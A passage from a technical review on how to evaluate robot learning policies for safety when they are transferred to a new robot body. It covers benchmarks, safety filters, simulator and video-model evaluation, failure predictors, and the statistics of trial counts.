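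The benchmark tests for hazards at three points in a task. The bottle on the can is a hazard from the start. During the movement, the robot might knock over a stack of cans or carry a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses. Afterwards, an orange dropped from too high may roll off its plate, so the simulation runs for five more seconds with the robot held still. Each policy attempted each task 30 times.

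| When the hazard arises | Task succeeded | Succeeded safely | Broke the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the movement | 30.5% | 3.8% | 91.8% |
| During the movement | 34.8% | 17.1% | 67.9% |
| After the task | 35.2% | 5.6% | 52.1% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 69.7% |

Luo and colleagues deliberately built tasks in which the obvious solution is unsafe, and about 71% of the successful attempts were unsafe. Because of that design, the figure does not estimate how often robots are unsafe in ordinary work. The automatic scoring seems reliable, since it agreed closely with people who judged 240 videos without seeing its results.

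The policies that completed more tasks were again not consistently safer. π0.5 completed more tasks than DreamZero (41% against 31%) but broke more of the rules about movement (72% against 63%). GR00T left the fewest hazards behind after a task, but it completed only 11% of its tasks, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it may rarely have got as far as placing the object. A low violation rate can therefore mean that a policy hardly does anything, so violation rates need to be read together with success rates.

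When the instruction described the specific hazard, the policies' success rate fell from 33.7% to 22.0%, and their safe success rate fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. A warning about a new body, such as "this arm is heavier than the last one", might not help much either, although nobody tested that here.

One remedy is to define success more strictly. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, did this for a four-legged Unitree Go2 that follows spoken-style directions through a building. A trial counts only if the robot reaches its goal without touching anything. Two methods made 20 attempts in each of three settings, on the same model of robot:

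| Setting | Existing method | Method trained to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Bedroom | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Room to room | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The simulations are more informative about scoring. In some simulators, a robot that walks into a wall slides along it and continues. The researchers changed this so that the wall blocked the robot. The success rate of the JanusVLN policy then fell from 58.0% to 24.8%, and that of DualVLN, the existing method in the table, fell from 65.3% to 51.5%. The policies and routes were the same, which means much of their apparent success depended on being allowed to slide along walls.

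Under the stricter score, a robot that stops halfway down the hall still fails in the same way as one that reaches the end after hitting a door frame. Telling them apart requires separate counts of arrivals and contacts.

### Safety filters with an outdated body model

Developers can also add a safety filter, a separate controller that alters or blocks a policy's commands when they would break a physical limit. It runs alongside the policy, so the policy doesn't need retraining. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues built one that protects the whole arm (*VLPSA*, 2026).

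Their filter divides the workspace into small cells and marks those that contain an obstacle. From this map it calculates a smooth function h, which is zero at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space. It then checks several hundred points on the robot and requires each of them to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

α is a positive constant that sets how quickly a point may approach an obstacle. If h were simply the distance to the obstacle and α were 2 per second, a point 10 cm away could approach at up to 20 cm per second, and a point 2 cm away at up to 4 cm per second. The filter searches for the joint speeds that best follow the policy's intended path while meeting the condition at every point.

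Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark and an earlier filter that protects only the gripper. All tests used a Franka Panda arm, and each method was run for 1,600 episodes.

| Method | No collision | Task succeeded | Succeeded without collision |
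|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter, gripper only | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| New filter, without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| New filter, with the held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The full filter cut collisions from 76.9% of episodes to 8.8%. Someone choosing by success rate would pick the earlier filter, even though the robot collided three times as often with it as with the full filter. The robot succeeded without a collision almost equally often with either filter.

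The experiment in the third row comes closest to testing a filter with an outdated body model. When the gripper picks up a box, the box can hit things too. A filter that doesn't add the box to its model still protects only the empty gripper, and collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3% of episodes. The robot was otherwise the same. A longer gripper or a new tool that nobody enters in the filter's settings should cause the same kind of error, but for the whole task instead of only while the robot holds something.

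The filter of Hu and colleagues represents the gripper as an ellipsoid of fixed size at a fixed offset from the wrist. Their proof that the gripper can't hit the obstacle assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the real gripper. If a technician fits fingers that stick out 3 cm beyond the ellipsoid, the fingertips may already be pressing into someone's hand when the filter calculates a clearance of 2 cm.

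Keeping the old body model can also cause subtler errors:

- The filter uses the robot's Jacobian to predict how each point will move. If a new base has rotated axes, a correction that should move the elbow away from a person can move it towards them.
- The filter assumes that the motors follow its speed commands closely. An arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 cm to stop from one metre a second. If the same motors have to brake twice the inertia, it needs 20 cm, and a filter that expects the shorter distance will brake too late.
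- The filter of Wilkinson and colleagues ignores sensor readings close to where it calculates the robot to be, so that the arm doesn't try to avoid itself. With the wrong geometry, it could ignore readings from a person's hand beside the arm. It could also mistake the real gripper for an obstacle and make the arm dodge its own gripper.

The fault is hard to detect because the filter's calculation looks normal in each case. If the residual alarm uses the same body model, the filter and the alarm can fail together. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition of ISO 10218-1 calls for verifying software safety settings, for example with checksums. A checksum can reveal that someone has altered the settings, but it will still match if a technician changes the gripper and leaves the settings alone.

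A filter can also have limits unrelated to the body. An obstacle can move too fast for the sensors or motors to keep up, and the cameras may not detect it at all. Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter on a real Franka FR3 that was putting a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The filter updated its commands 150 times a second, while the policy produced 10 new plans a second. In the longest demonstration, the robot finished its task twice without the safety function falling to zero. This shows that the method can work near a moving person, but the paper gives no collision rate for the real arm.

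### Linking an accident to a change of body

None of these experiments measured injuries to people. Accident reports can record them, but a sudden violent movement does not by itself show that a policy failed to transfer. A reversed axis, a wrong load setting, a loose sensor cable and a late camera image can all make an arm swing in much the same way. A walking robot may thrash when someone hangs it from a frame, even though the robot and its policy have not changed, because moving its legs no longer corrects the tilt that its sensors measure.

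Investigators can narrow down the cause of an accident by comparing the recorded commands with the measured joint movements. If the joints followed the commands and those commands would have been safe on the old arm, the change of body is a likely cause. If the joints departed from the commands, the motors, the low-level controller or the load settings are better places to look. They also need a record of which robots the policy was trained on, which version was running, and what anyone had changed since it last worked, because a video of the accident doesn't contain this information.

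## How well tests without the robot predict its behaviour

Developers want to identify dangerous policies before a new robot moves near anyone. They can compare a policy's commands with recordings from the robot, or run the policy in a simulated copy of the robot or in a model that generates video. They can also train a second network to warn of failures while the policy runs. Researchers have checked each method against real trials, but mostly on robots that the policy or the test already covered.

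### Errors on recorded data

The least demanding test needs only recordings of a person steering the new robot. Software gives the policy the images from each moment and measures how far the policy's command differs from the person's. Zha and colleagues did this for LAP-3B and two of its matched policies, using recordings from robots absent from the training data. They also calculated the validation loss, the quantity that training minimises, measured on data kept out of training.

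| Policy | Prediction error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| LAP-3B, trained with phrases | 0.151 | 0.049 |
| Matched policy trained with compressed symbols | 0.168 | 0.051 |
| Matched policy whose larger part had no commands to predict | 0.189 | 0.052 |

LAP-3B's error was 10% lower than the next policy's, and its loss was 4% lower. On the real arms, it succeeded about twice as often as the best matched policy. Zha and colleagues partly attribute this success to the lower error. That is plausible, but nobody could have predicted a doubling from those two small differences.

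Small differences can matter so much because a recording doesn't change with the policy's commands. After a bad command, the next recorded image still comes from the person's successful movement. On the robot, the next image shows the result of the bad command, and the policy may have no training examples that resemble it.

Suppose a task takes 50 decisions and one serious mistake ruins it. A policy that makes such a mistake in 1.3% of its decisions completes 52% of its tasks (0.987<sup>50</sup>). A policy with a rate of 2.6% completes 27%. Both policies avoid such mistakes in more than 97% of their decisions, so their average errors on recorded data could be almost the same.

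An average also doesn't show whether the errors point the same way. If each of 100 commands is off by a millimetre and nothing corrects the motion, the gripper typically ends up about a centimetre off when the errors point in random directions, but 10 cm off when they all point the same way. The measure can also penalise a good policy. If the operator took a cup by the rim and the policy would take it by the handle, many of the policy's commands count as errors.

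A low error on recordings from the new robot makes some faults unlikely. A reversed axis, a wrong unit or the wrong normalisation statistics would show up as an error in nearly every command, provided that the recorded commands use the same conventions as the robot's current controller. But the test never runs the policy's commands on the robot, so it can't reveal excessive force or the effect of a late image. It also misses any wear since the recordings were made.

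Some claims about larger models rest only on tests with recorded data. Zha and colleagues found that the loss on such data kept falling as they scaled their method up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't report robot trials for those models, so it is unclear how much better the larger ones would control a new arm.

### Simulated copies of the robot

In a simulator, each command moves the arm and changes the next image, so mistakes can build up as they would in reality. To test whether simulated results predict real ones, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot and compare the success rates. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, while a rank correlation measures how well the simulated and real rankings of the policies agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none.

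*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric finds the largest gap in real success between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps across policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies counts for little.

Three comparisons give an idea of the results:

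- *DREAM* (2026) ran three policies in simulated reconstructions of real scenes. It found an r of 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, and the order was right both times. However, three policies have only six possible orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six.
- *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five policies in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real test scenes, with published results from real robots. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs, was 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator put eight of the ten pairs in the right order and two in the wrong one.
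- *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a large simulated benchmark but compared it with real trials on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings, and a third failed in both.

A simulator can rank policies perfectly but predict their failure rates badly. Suppose three policies fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of real trials, but in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated ones. The order is right and the correlation r is exactly 1, but the simulated failure rates are all ten times too low. The mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for surgical robots, would reveal this. It is the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one, which here is 18 percentage points.

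*DREAM* was biased in the other direction. Its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, except for one policy on one task, where they matched. Developers could use such a simulator to choose between policies, but they would need real trials to learn how often the chosen one fails.

Simulated tests can get even the safety ranking wrong. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on a Franka arm and in simulation. The tasks involved cluttered scenes and a cabinet drawer, with some changes to the objects' appearance or position. They tested each of the 12 combinations of policy and setting 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm.

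| Measure | Pearson's r between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without breaking a safety rule | 0.88 |
| Breaking a safety rule | 0.09 |

Simulation predicted a policy's success well but was almost no help in predicting how often it would break a safety rule. When one policy broke the rules more often than another in simulation, it also did so on the real robot in only two of six cases. Simulation did reproduce some kinds of unsafe behaviour. For example, the GR00T policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot.

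Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because software judged the simulated runs from exact object positions while an operator judged the real ones. The scenes also matched only approximately, and thirty runs give a noisy estimate of an uncommon event. But a developer who relies on simulation to estimate a violation rate will usually face the same problems. The result comes from one arm, so it doesn't show whether changing the body makes the agreement worse.

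If its dimensions are right, a simulated copy of the robot can rule out some problems that recordings can't, such as targets beyond the arm's reach or an elbow that hits a shelf. But engineers often build the copy and the inverse kinematics from the same description file. If that file lists the forearm as 5 cm shorter than it is, both share the mistake, and the gripper reaches the cup in simulation but misses it on the real robot.

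Contact is harder to simulate than geometry. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when a policy should refuse to act, calls the transfer of force thresholds from simulation to real robots the central open question. Many simulators pause until the policy sends its next command, so they leave out delay unless engineers add it. A simulator built from a model number models worn and new arms the same way, and would have missed the large difference that Lee and colleagues found between two Franka units. The gap between simulation and reality can also depend on the body, as it did for the UMI policy on the unusual OpenYAM arm in *OmniAct*.

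### Video models as simulators

Building a simulated scene by hand takes time, especially with cloth or liquids. A learned video simulator replaces the hand-built scene with generated images:

1. The video model receives an image of the starting scene and the policy's first commands.
2. It generates the images that the robot's cameras would record next.
3. The policy responds to those images with new commands, and the cycle repeats.
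4. A person or another model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tested this method against more than 1,600 real trials, all on the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot. The video model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The team also edited the starting images to add new objects or backgrounds, then recreated those scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success correlated at r = 0.86 across the types of change.

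Other evaluators report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), which used an automated judge, found an r of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies and found that predicted success rates differed from real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points. A good video model can therefore estimate both success rates and rankings, at least for the policies and conditions tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the video.

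A video model that can generate many kinds of robot may have been tested as an evaluator on only some of them. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) describes an "omni-embodiment" video model trained on four kinds of robot and on human hands. Wu and Gao checked its evaluations of seven policies, all for the Franka setup used in the DROID dataset, which supplied 21,904 of the model's training recordings. The r was 0.852 and the rank correlation was 0.75.

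That test also replayed commands recorded on the real robot, so the policies never had to respond to the generated images. Because it requires running the real trials first, the test checks the video model but can't yet replace trials on a new arm.

In *XEWorld*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four video models on robot bodies absent from their training. They simulated five two-armed robots in identical scenes, trained the models on three and held out the Piper and the Franka. The table gives the share of tracked points on the generated robot that were close to their correct positions, within about a tenth of the robot's size in the image.

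| Video model | Training robots | Piper | Franka |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 41.2% | 39.5% | 32.0% |
| Ctrl-World | 46.8% | 45.2% | 39.2% |
| EnerVerse-AC | 51.2% | 50.8% | 38.5% |
| The researchers' own model | 59.6% | 59.3% | 45.6% |

All four models were clearly less accurate on the Franka than on the training robots, but nearly as accurate on the Piper, which looks more like them. The two held-out robots differ from the training robots in reach by similar amounts. In a separate comparison of all five robots, image error correlated more strongly with differences in appearance (0.81) than with differences in reach (0.55). Five robots are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that a model could produce a convincing video of the wrong movement for an arm that looks familiar but has unfamiliar geometry.

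After training on 25 recordings from the Franka, a new robot, Chen and colleagues' model had 30% less image error on that robot but 69% more on the UR5, which it had already been trained on. They scored the model's videos but did not use them to judge policies, so the study doesn't show how often such judgements would be wrong on a new body.

An invented but plausible outcome can make a bad policy look better. *DreamTrue* compared generated videos of 240 movements from four policies with the results in a conventional simulator. Its baseline video models tended to complete grasps that had actually failed. Suppose a model turns a fraction q of all failures into successes. A policy with a true success rate s then appears to have a rate of

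s + q(1 − s)

If q is 0.1, a rate of 20% becomes 28%, and a rate of 90% becomes 91%. The order of the policies stays the same, so a good ranking can hide this fault. The baseline results in *DreamTrue* fit the line 0.087 + 0.919s, which is almost exactly the 0.08 + 0.92s that the formula gives when q is 0.08. Extra training on the consequences of different commands reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points.

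On a new body, q could be much larger. A model trained mostly on grippers lifting the cups they close on might show a successful lift even when the new fingers are too short to hold the cup. If this happens more often with one policy than another, the ranking of the policies will also be wrong.

Video models are more useful for finding hazards than for ruling them out. The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes in which a policy could follow its instruction and still cause harm. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop that had scissors on the keyboard when told to close it. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props. Engineers can use props to safely check a hazard found in video, and they lose only a little time if the hazard isn't real.

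Generated videos without accidents are weak evidence that a robot is safe, because the video model may have left out a collision or moved a person's hand aside when the arm should have hit it. *StressDream* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by steering the model towards failures described in words, which ordinary generation may miss. This makes the search more thorough, but the resulting videos don't show how likely each failure is.

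Video also leaves out much of what matters when a robot touches something. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their model imitated arm movements well but had trouble with realistic object interaction. In one of the Gemini team's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Even a perfect video wouldn't show how hard an arm is pressing on a table. The generated world can also be paused until the policy responds, which hides delay, and the model has no information about wear on a particular robot unless its recordings show the effects.

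### Failure predictors

A failure predictor runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the task seems likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. Other predictors detect disagreement between successive plans or unfamiliar inputs. The residual alarm of a self-model instead compares expected and measured movement.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines the two basic measures. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which an alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which one does. An alarm counts as a detection even if it sounds after the robot's mistake. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore counts only alarms that came no later than the mistake. Podolinsky, Yang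 and colleagues also trained their predictor, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the mistake.

The table gives the share of failures that VLA-TuG caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20%.

| Setting | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ordinary new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| Simulation, new type of skill | 67.8% | 39.0% |
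| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

On new tasks with the real robot, VLA-TuG was only slightly better than random alarms. The robot was the same throughout, so VLA-TuG could do even worse on a new body.

Users also need a threshold at which the alarm sounds. Podolinsky and colleagues used separate calibration runs to choose one that would meet two targets, a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detection. In some cases no threshold could meet both, and the method flagged these cases. When the method found a threshold, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On new simulated tasks, false alarms stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of experiments, depending on the target. With two earlier calibration methods, they did so in at most 21%.

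Other changes also make failure predictors less reliable. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a real Franka with clutter, new objects and different lighting, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For the policy π0, the original *SAFE* method scored 0.41 and a version trained and calibrated on deliberately altered scenes scored 0.54, both below the 0.73 that predicting failure every time would have scored. For another policy, π0-FAST, the improved version scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

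Changing the policy can hurt a failure predictor as much as changing the scene. In *Foresight* (2026), a predictor trained on runs of π0.5 scored 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the predictor was trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, the score was 0.56. The paper suggests that a predictor trained on ACT may mistake another policy's recovery from an error for a failure.

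Some evidence suggests that visible failures look similar on different robots. In *FailSafe* (2025), a model trained to correct failures on a Franka raised an xArm 6's success at stacking cubes from 56% to 76%. *FPC-VLA* (2025) reports competitive success on a simulated WidowX with a failure supervisor trained only on data from another robot. Both results concern task success, not missed failures or false alarms, so they don't show that an alarm threshold set on one robot still works on another.

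An alarm meant to warn of a policy's failures may not work on a new body. A new gripper may change the policy's internal activity so much that the alarm sounds on every run. If only the link lengths have changed, the images may look familiar and the policy may assign high confidence to a command that suited the old arm, so the alarm doesn't sound until the gripper has missed.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of successful runs. If the policy fails half the time, 89% of alarms are correct. If it fails in 2% of runs, only 14% are. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that one type of threshold caught many more failures but caused more false alarms, so the right choice depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm is worse.

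Some systems recognise a failure only once it is under way. *FailureGen* (2026) trained a video-based detector with generated examples of failures on a two-armed YAM robot. The detector caught 33 of 36 real failures, compared with 28 for the best version trained only on real data. Detection at that stage may be early enough to stop a robot from stacking parts badly, but not to prevent a collision.

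An early warning depends on how often the predictor runs. VLA-TuG calculates its score in about a tenth of a millisecond, but in the simulated tests it received new information from the policy only every 400 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre a second travels 40 cm in that time. Wear can also change the scores gradually after calibration, so a threshold may become unreliable even if no parts are replaced.

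A lack of warnings from a predictor is weak evidence of safe contact, partly because developers usually label training runs by task success. A predictor trained on those labels can learn not to flag harmful collisions that don't stop the robot from finishing its task.

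## Assessing a policy on the new robot before deployment

Recordings, simulators and failure predictors can expose some faults before a new robot moves, but they give little information about how hard it presses on things or how quickly it stops. Engineers have to measure both on the robot itself. Published papers are of limited help because most report how often a robot succeeded but not what people did to keep it working safely.

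### What a success rate leaves out

Domae and colleagues examined 21 robot-learning methods, some of them groups of related systems. Three researchers independently judged what each method shares between robots and where most of the work remains when the method is moved to a new robot. They chose from four kinds of work: connecting a plan to skills the robot already has, matching commands to its controller, making stable contact with objects, and stopping safely or recovering after a failure.

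No method fell into the safety and recovery category, which the coding rules reserved for methods in which stopping, retrying or recovery is a central unsolved part. The empty category mainly shows that researchers have concentrated on other problems. It doesn't mean that robots now stop and recover reliably.

The coders agreed much less about where work remains (Fleiss' kappa 0.33) than about what a method shares (0.78). Kappa is 0 if coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. All three coders made the same choice about where work remains for only 10 of the 21 methods. Most disagreements were about whether the main remaining work was matching commands or making contact. The results are therefore a poor guide to which of those two problems a method leaves unsolved, but the disagreement weakens the finding about safety much less.

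In a more direct check of nine groups of methods, Domae and colleagues could not find any counts of stops, interventions or recoveries for seven of them, either in the papers or in their public supplements. The OpenVLA papers, for example, describe some recoveries but don't count them. The nine groups were chosen as illustrations, not at random, so the proportion across the field may differ. But without such counts, readers can't distinguish a robot that succeeds 80% of the time on its own from one whose operator had to catch the arm in every fifth trial.

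Domae and colleagues propose a report card with 11 items. Researchers would state the source robots, the target robot, what the method reuses and which components they changed. They would also report the data they collected on the new robot, any model updates, the calibration, the robot time and resets, all stops, unsafe contacts and interventions, the evaluation trials, and the causes of failure.

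They also suggest plotting performance against one measure of the work done on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations. Suppose two policies both succeed 80% of the time after 100 demonstrations, but after five, one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 20%. Testing only at 100 would miss this difference, which matters a lot to a company with little time. But if the horizontal axis shows only the number of demonstrations, a method that needs five demonstrations and a week of calibration will still appear to need little work.

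For failures, they use four groups of causes, which can be applied to a robot that fails to pick up a cup:

- Semantics and perception: the robot reaches for a bowl because it has misidentified the cup.
- Robot data and interfaces: the policy's commands don't match the new controller's rate or format.
- Correspondence between bodies: the cup is within the old arm's reach but not the new one's.
- Execution on the new robot: the gripper reaches the cup and it slips, or the robot stops and cannot resume.

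The last group also includes unsafe motion. Unless engineers also record contacts in successful trials, they will miss cases where the robot hits someone's arm and then delivers the cup.

### Eight steps on the new robot

The report card describes what happened during an adaptation, but deciding whether to let people near the robot also requires pass-or-fail tests. The sequence below starts with low-energy tests and ends with tests that depend on all the earlier ones. Experiments or calculations support many of the individual checks, but the order and most of the numerical limits are engineering judgement.

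| Step | Pass if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the two bodies item by item | No item is blank, and every difference has a fix or a later test | Experiments on most items; judgement on whether the list is complete |
| 2. Send single commands | Each movement has the right sign, a direction within 5° and a size within 10%; the robot refuses commands beyond its limits | Derivation and simulation; judgement on the tolerances |
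| 3. Measure self-prediction | The error is below 2 cm at 59 random poses and wherever people's hands will be | Self-model experiments and statistics; judgement on the 2 cm |
| 4. Test stopping and the safety filter | Every stop is within the assumed distance and the load stays in the gripper; the filter keeps its margin with the real tool and load | Calculation, simulation, standards |
| 5. Run slowly and gently with nobody near | 20 runs in a row have no unplanned contact, growing oscillation or manual stop | Collision experiments; judgement on the number |
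| 6. Run at full speed with nobody near | Success, harmful contacts and forces all meet limits set in advance | Statistics and contact limits; judgement on acceptable risk |
| 7. Induce faults | The robot stops or raises an alarm every time, and moves again only on command | Mostly judgement |
| 8. Return to the old body, if the policy will serve both | Stored inputs produce the same commands as before, and repeat trials show no new harmful contacts | Indirect evidence |

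The comparison of bodies should cover link lengths, masses, grippers, cameras, controllers and command formats. It should also include software versions, normalisation statistics and safety filter settings. Engineers should measure the important values instead of copying them from the robot's description file, which may be wrong. Small differences matter too, as the trials with a new gripper and with two arms of the same model showed.

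Before sending single commands, engineers should check at low speed that the emergency stop works. They should send the commands through the same software that the policy will use, because sending centimetres straight to the controller would not reveal a fault in the normalisation. They command a small movement in both directions along each axis, then a turn of each joint, and measure the results with a ruler or an external camera. They also send the command to stay still, which should produce no movement, and a one-second stream of commands to check the rate.

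A robot with rotated axes can still reach a cup, so a successful reach doesn't show that the robot moves as commanded. A tight tolerance on direction makes sense because the learned policies that Cui and colleagues tested were sensitive to errors in it. Those policies were less sensitive to errors in movement size, but such errors also change the speed of a collision.

Testing a self-model's predictions requires an independent measurement of where the gripper and elbow are. Good predicted images and the model's own error estimate can't replace that measurement. Even if the policy has no learned self-model, its inverse kinematics and safety filter rely on a model of the body, which engineers can test in the same way.

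The test uses 59 random poses because, if 5% of the workspace had errors above 2 cm, the chance that all 59 would miss those places is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. So if all 59 pass, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of poses are within the limit. The other 5% could still include the spot where a person's hand rests, so that spot needs its own measurements. Engineers should also repeat some poses with the heaviest load and compare the predicted motor torques with the measured ones, because a position check alone can miss a heavier tool.

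The full stopping test comes after these measurements because the safety filter uses the same geometry. Engineers stop the arm at its highest permitted speed, with its heaviest load, in the poses where it takes longest to halt. They do this first with the emergency stop, then by triggering the sensors that protect people, and then by disconnecting the computer that runs the policy. The stopping distance includes how far the arm travels before the brakes take effect. An arm moving at one metre a second travels 10 cm if the controller takes a tenth of a second to react.

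Such tests can reveal a wrong setting but not a rare electrical fault. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of robotics standards committees, lists the default performance levels in ISO 10218-2, which grade reliability from a (lowest) to e (highest). An emergency stop needs level c, and a protective stop, which sensors or guards trigger, needs level d. A few dozen successful stops are far too few to demonstrate either level, so the evidence has to come from the safety system's design and components.

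Engineers can test the filter by pushing a block of foam towards the elbow, the gripper and any object in the gripper, since the filter's body model may leave out a held object.

The policy should attempt the whole task only after that, at no more than 250 millimetres a second, the highest reduced speed that ISO 10218-2 allows. At that speed an arm has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at one metre a second. Testers should place foam dummies where people's arms and heads would be and record every contact separately from the task result, because most successful runs among obstacles in the *EmbodiSteer* trials included a collision.

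A slow run hides some faults. If the camera image is 100 milliseconds old, an arm moving at the reduced speed has travelled 2.5 cm since the image was taken, while an arm moving at one metre a second has travelled 10 cm. The robot may therefore be stable in the slow test but oscillate at full speed, so people should stay out of reach during the full-speed runs too. The collision model described earlier can suggest which contacts to measure, but the limits apply to the real forces and pressures.

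The induced faults should resemble faults that could happen at the site. Engineers might cover a camera, move it by two centimetres, delay its images, add a kilogram to the tool or take the object out of the gripper. While the area is still clear, they can also fit longer fingers and leave the old settings in the safety filter to see whether a start-up check detects the mismatch.

Recovery after a stop should be tested separately. A policy that plans 50 commands at a time may have unused commands left when the robot stops. If someone moves the arm by hand and restarts it, those commands no longer suit its position. The robot should discard them, take new images and start slowly. There is little published evidence to guide the choice of these tests, one consequence of the gap that Domae and colleagues found.

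If engineers have retrained the policy for the new robot, its behaviour on the old one may have changed. The video model in *XEWorld* got worse on a familiar robot after such retraining, but this evidence is indirect because the model wasn't a policy. Evidence from after-effects in people is also indirect. Engineers can check for a change without running the robot by feeding the policy stored images and joint readings from the old robot and comparing its commands with those it gave before retraining. If the policy involves random noise, both runs must use the same noise. Any difference calls for new trials. With trials alone, engineers would need about 200 before retraining and 200 after it for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%.

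### How many trials are enough

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) notes that researchers commonly evaluate policies that learned from demonstrations with fewer than 50 trials. OmniAct's score on the real OpenYAM arm, 13 successes in 20, shows how little such a number can establish. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

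[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 13 in 20, this gives about 43% to 82%, so the robot might fail more often than it succeeds, or it might succeed four times in five. Even a perfect score leaves much uncertainty when trials are few. The table of intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) has a lower end of 72% for ten successes in ten, so an alarm that catches all ten induced faults could still miss more than a quarter of them in use.

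Trials can also leave it uncertain which of two policies is better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. The second policy still has an 11% probability of being better.

For harmful contacts, the usual hope is to see none. Engineers have to define them before the trials start, for example as any contact with a dummy above the force limit for that part of the body. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

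| Trials without a harmful contact | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean runs may justify moving from low to full speed with nobody near, but not letting people in, since as many as one run in seven could still end in a harmful contact. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, or about ten hours at two minutes each. Even a 1% rate may be far too high, because a busy robot would make about one harmful contact a day. Testing for rates low enough to be acceptable around people takes an impractical number of runs, so most of the assurance has to come from limits on speed and force, tested stopping functions and physical separation.

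Good robots can also fail the test. A robot with a true rate of one in 500, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a harmful contact. Extending the test after a contact makes it easier for an unsafe robot to pass. A plan that allowed one contact from the start would need 473 trials. If engineers instead plan for 299 and extend to 473 only after a contact, a robot with a true rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

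Some statistical methods let evaluators check the results repeatedly during testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one for comparing policies that lets evaluators stop once the evidence is strong enough, and it needs up to 70% fewer trials than a standard test. It distinguishes policies faster when it uses their progress through a task instead of success or failure. However, no such method can show that a robot meets the 1% limit in fewer than 299 trials at the same confidence, because a robot with a 1% rate would too often complete a shorter run cleanly.

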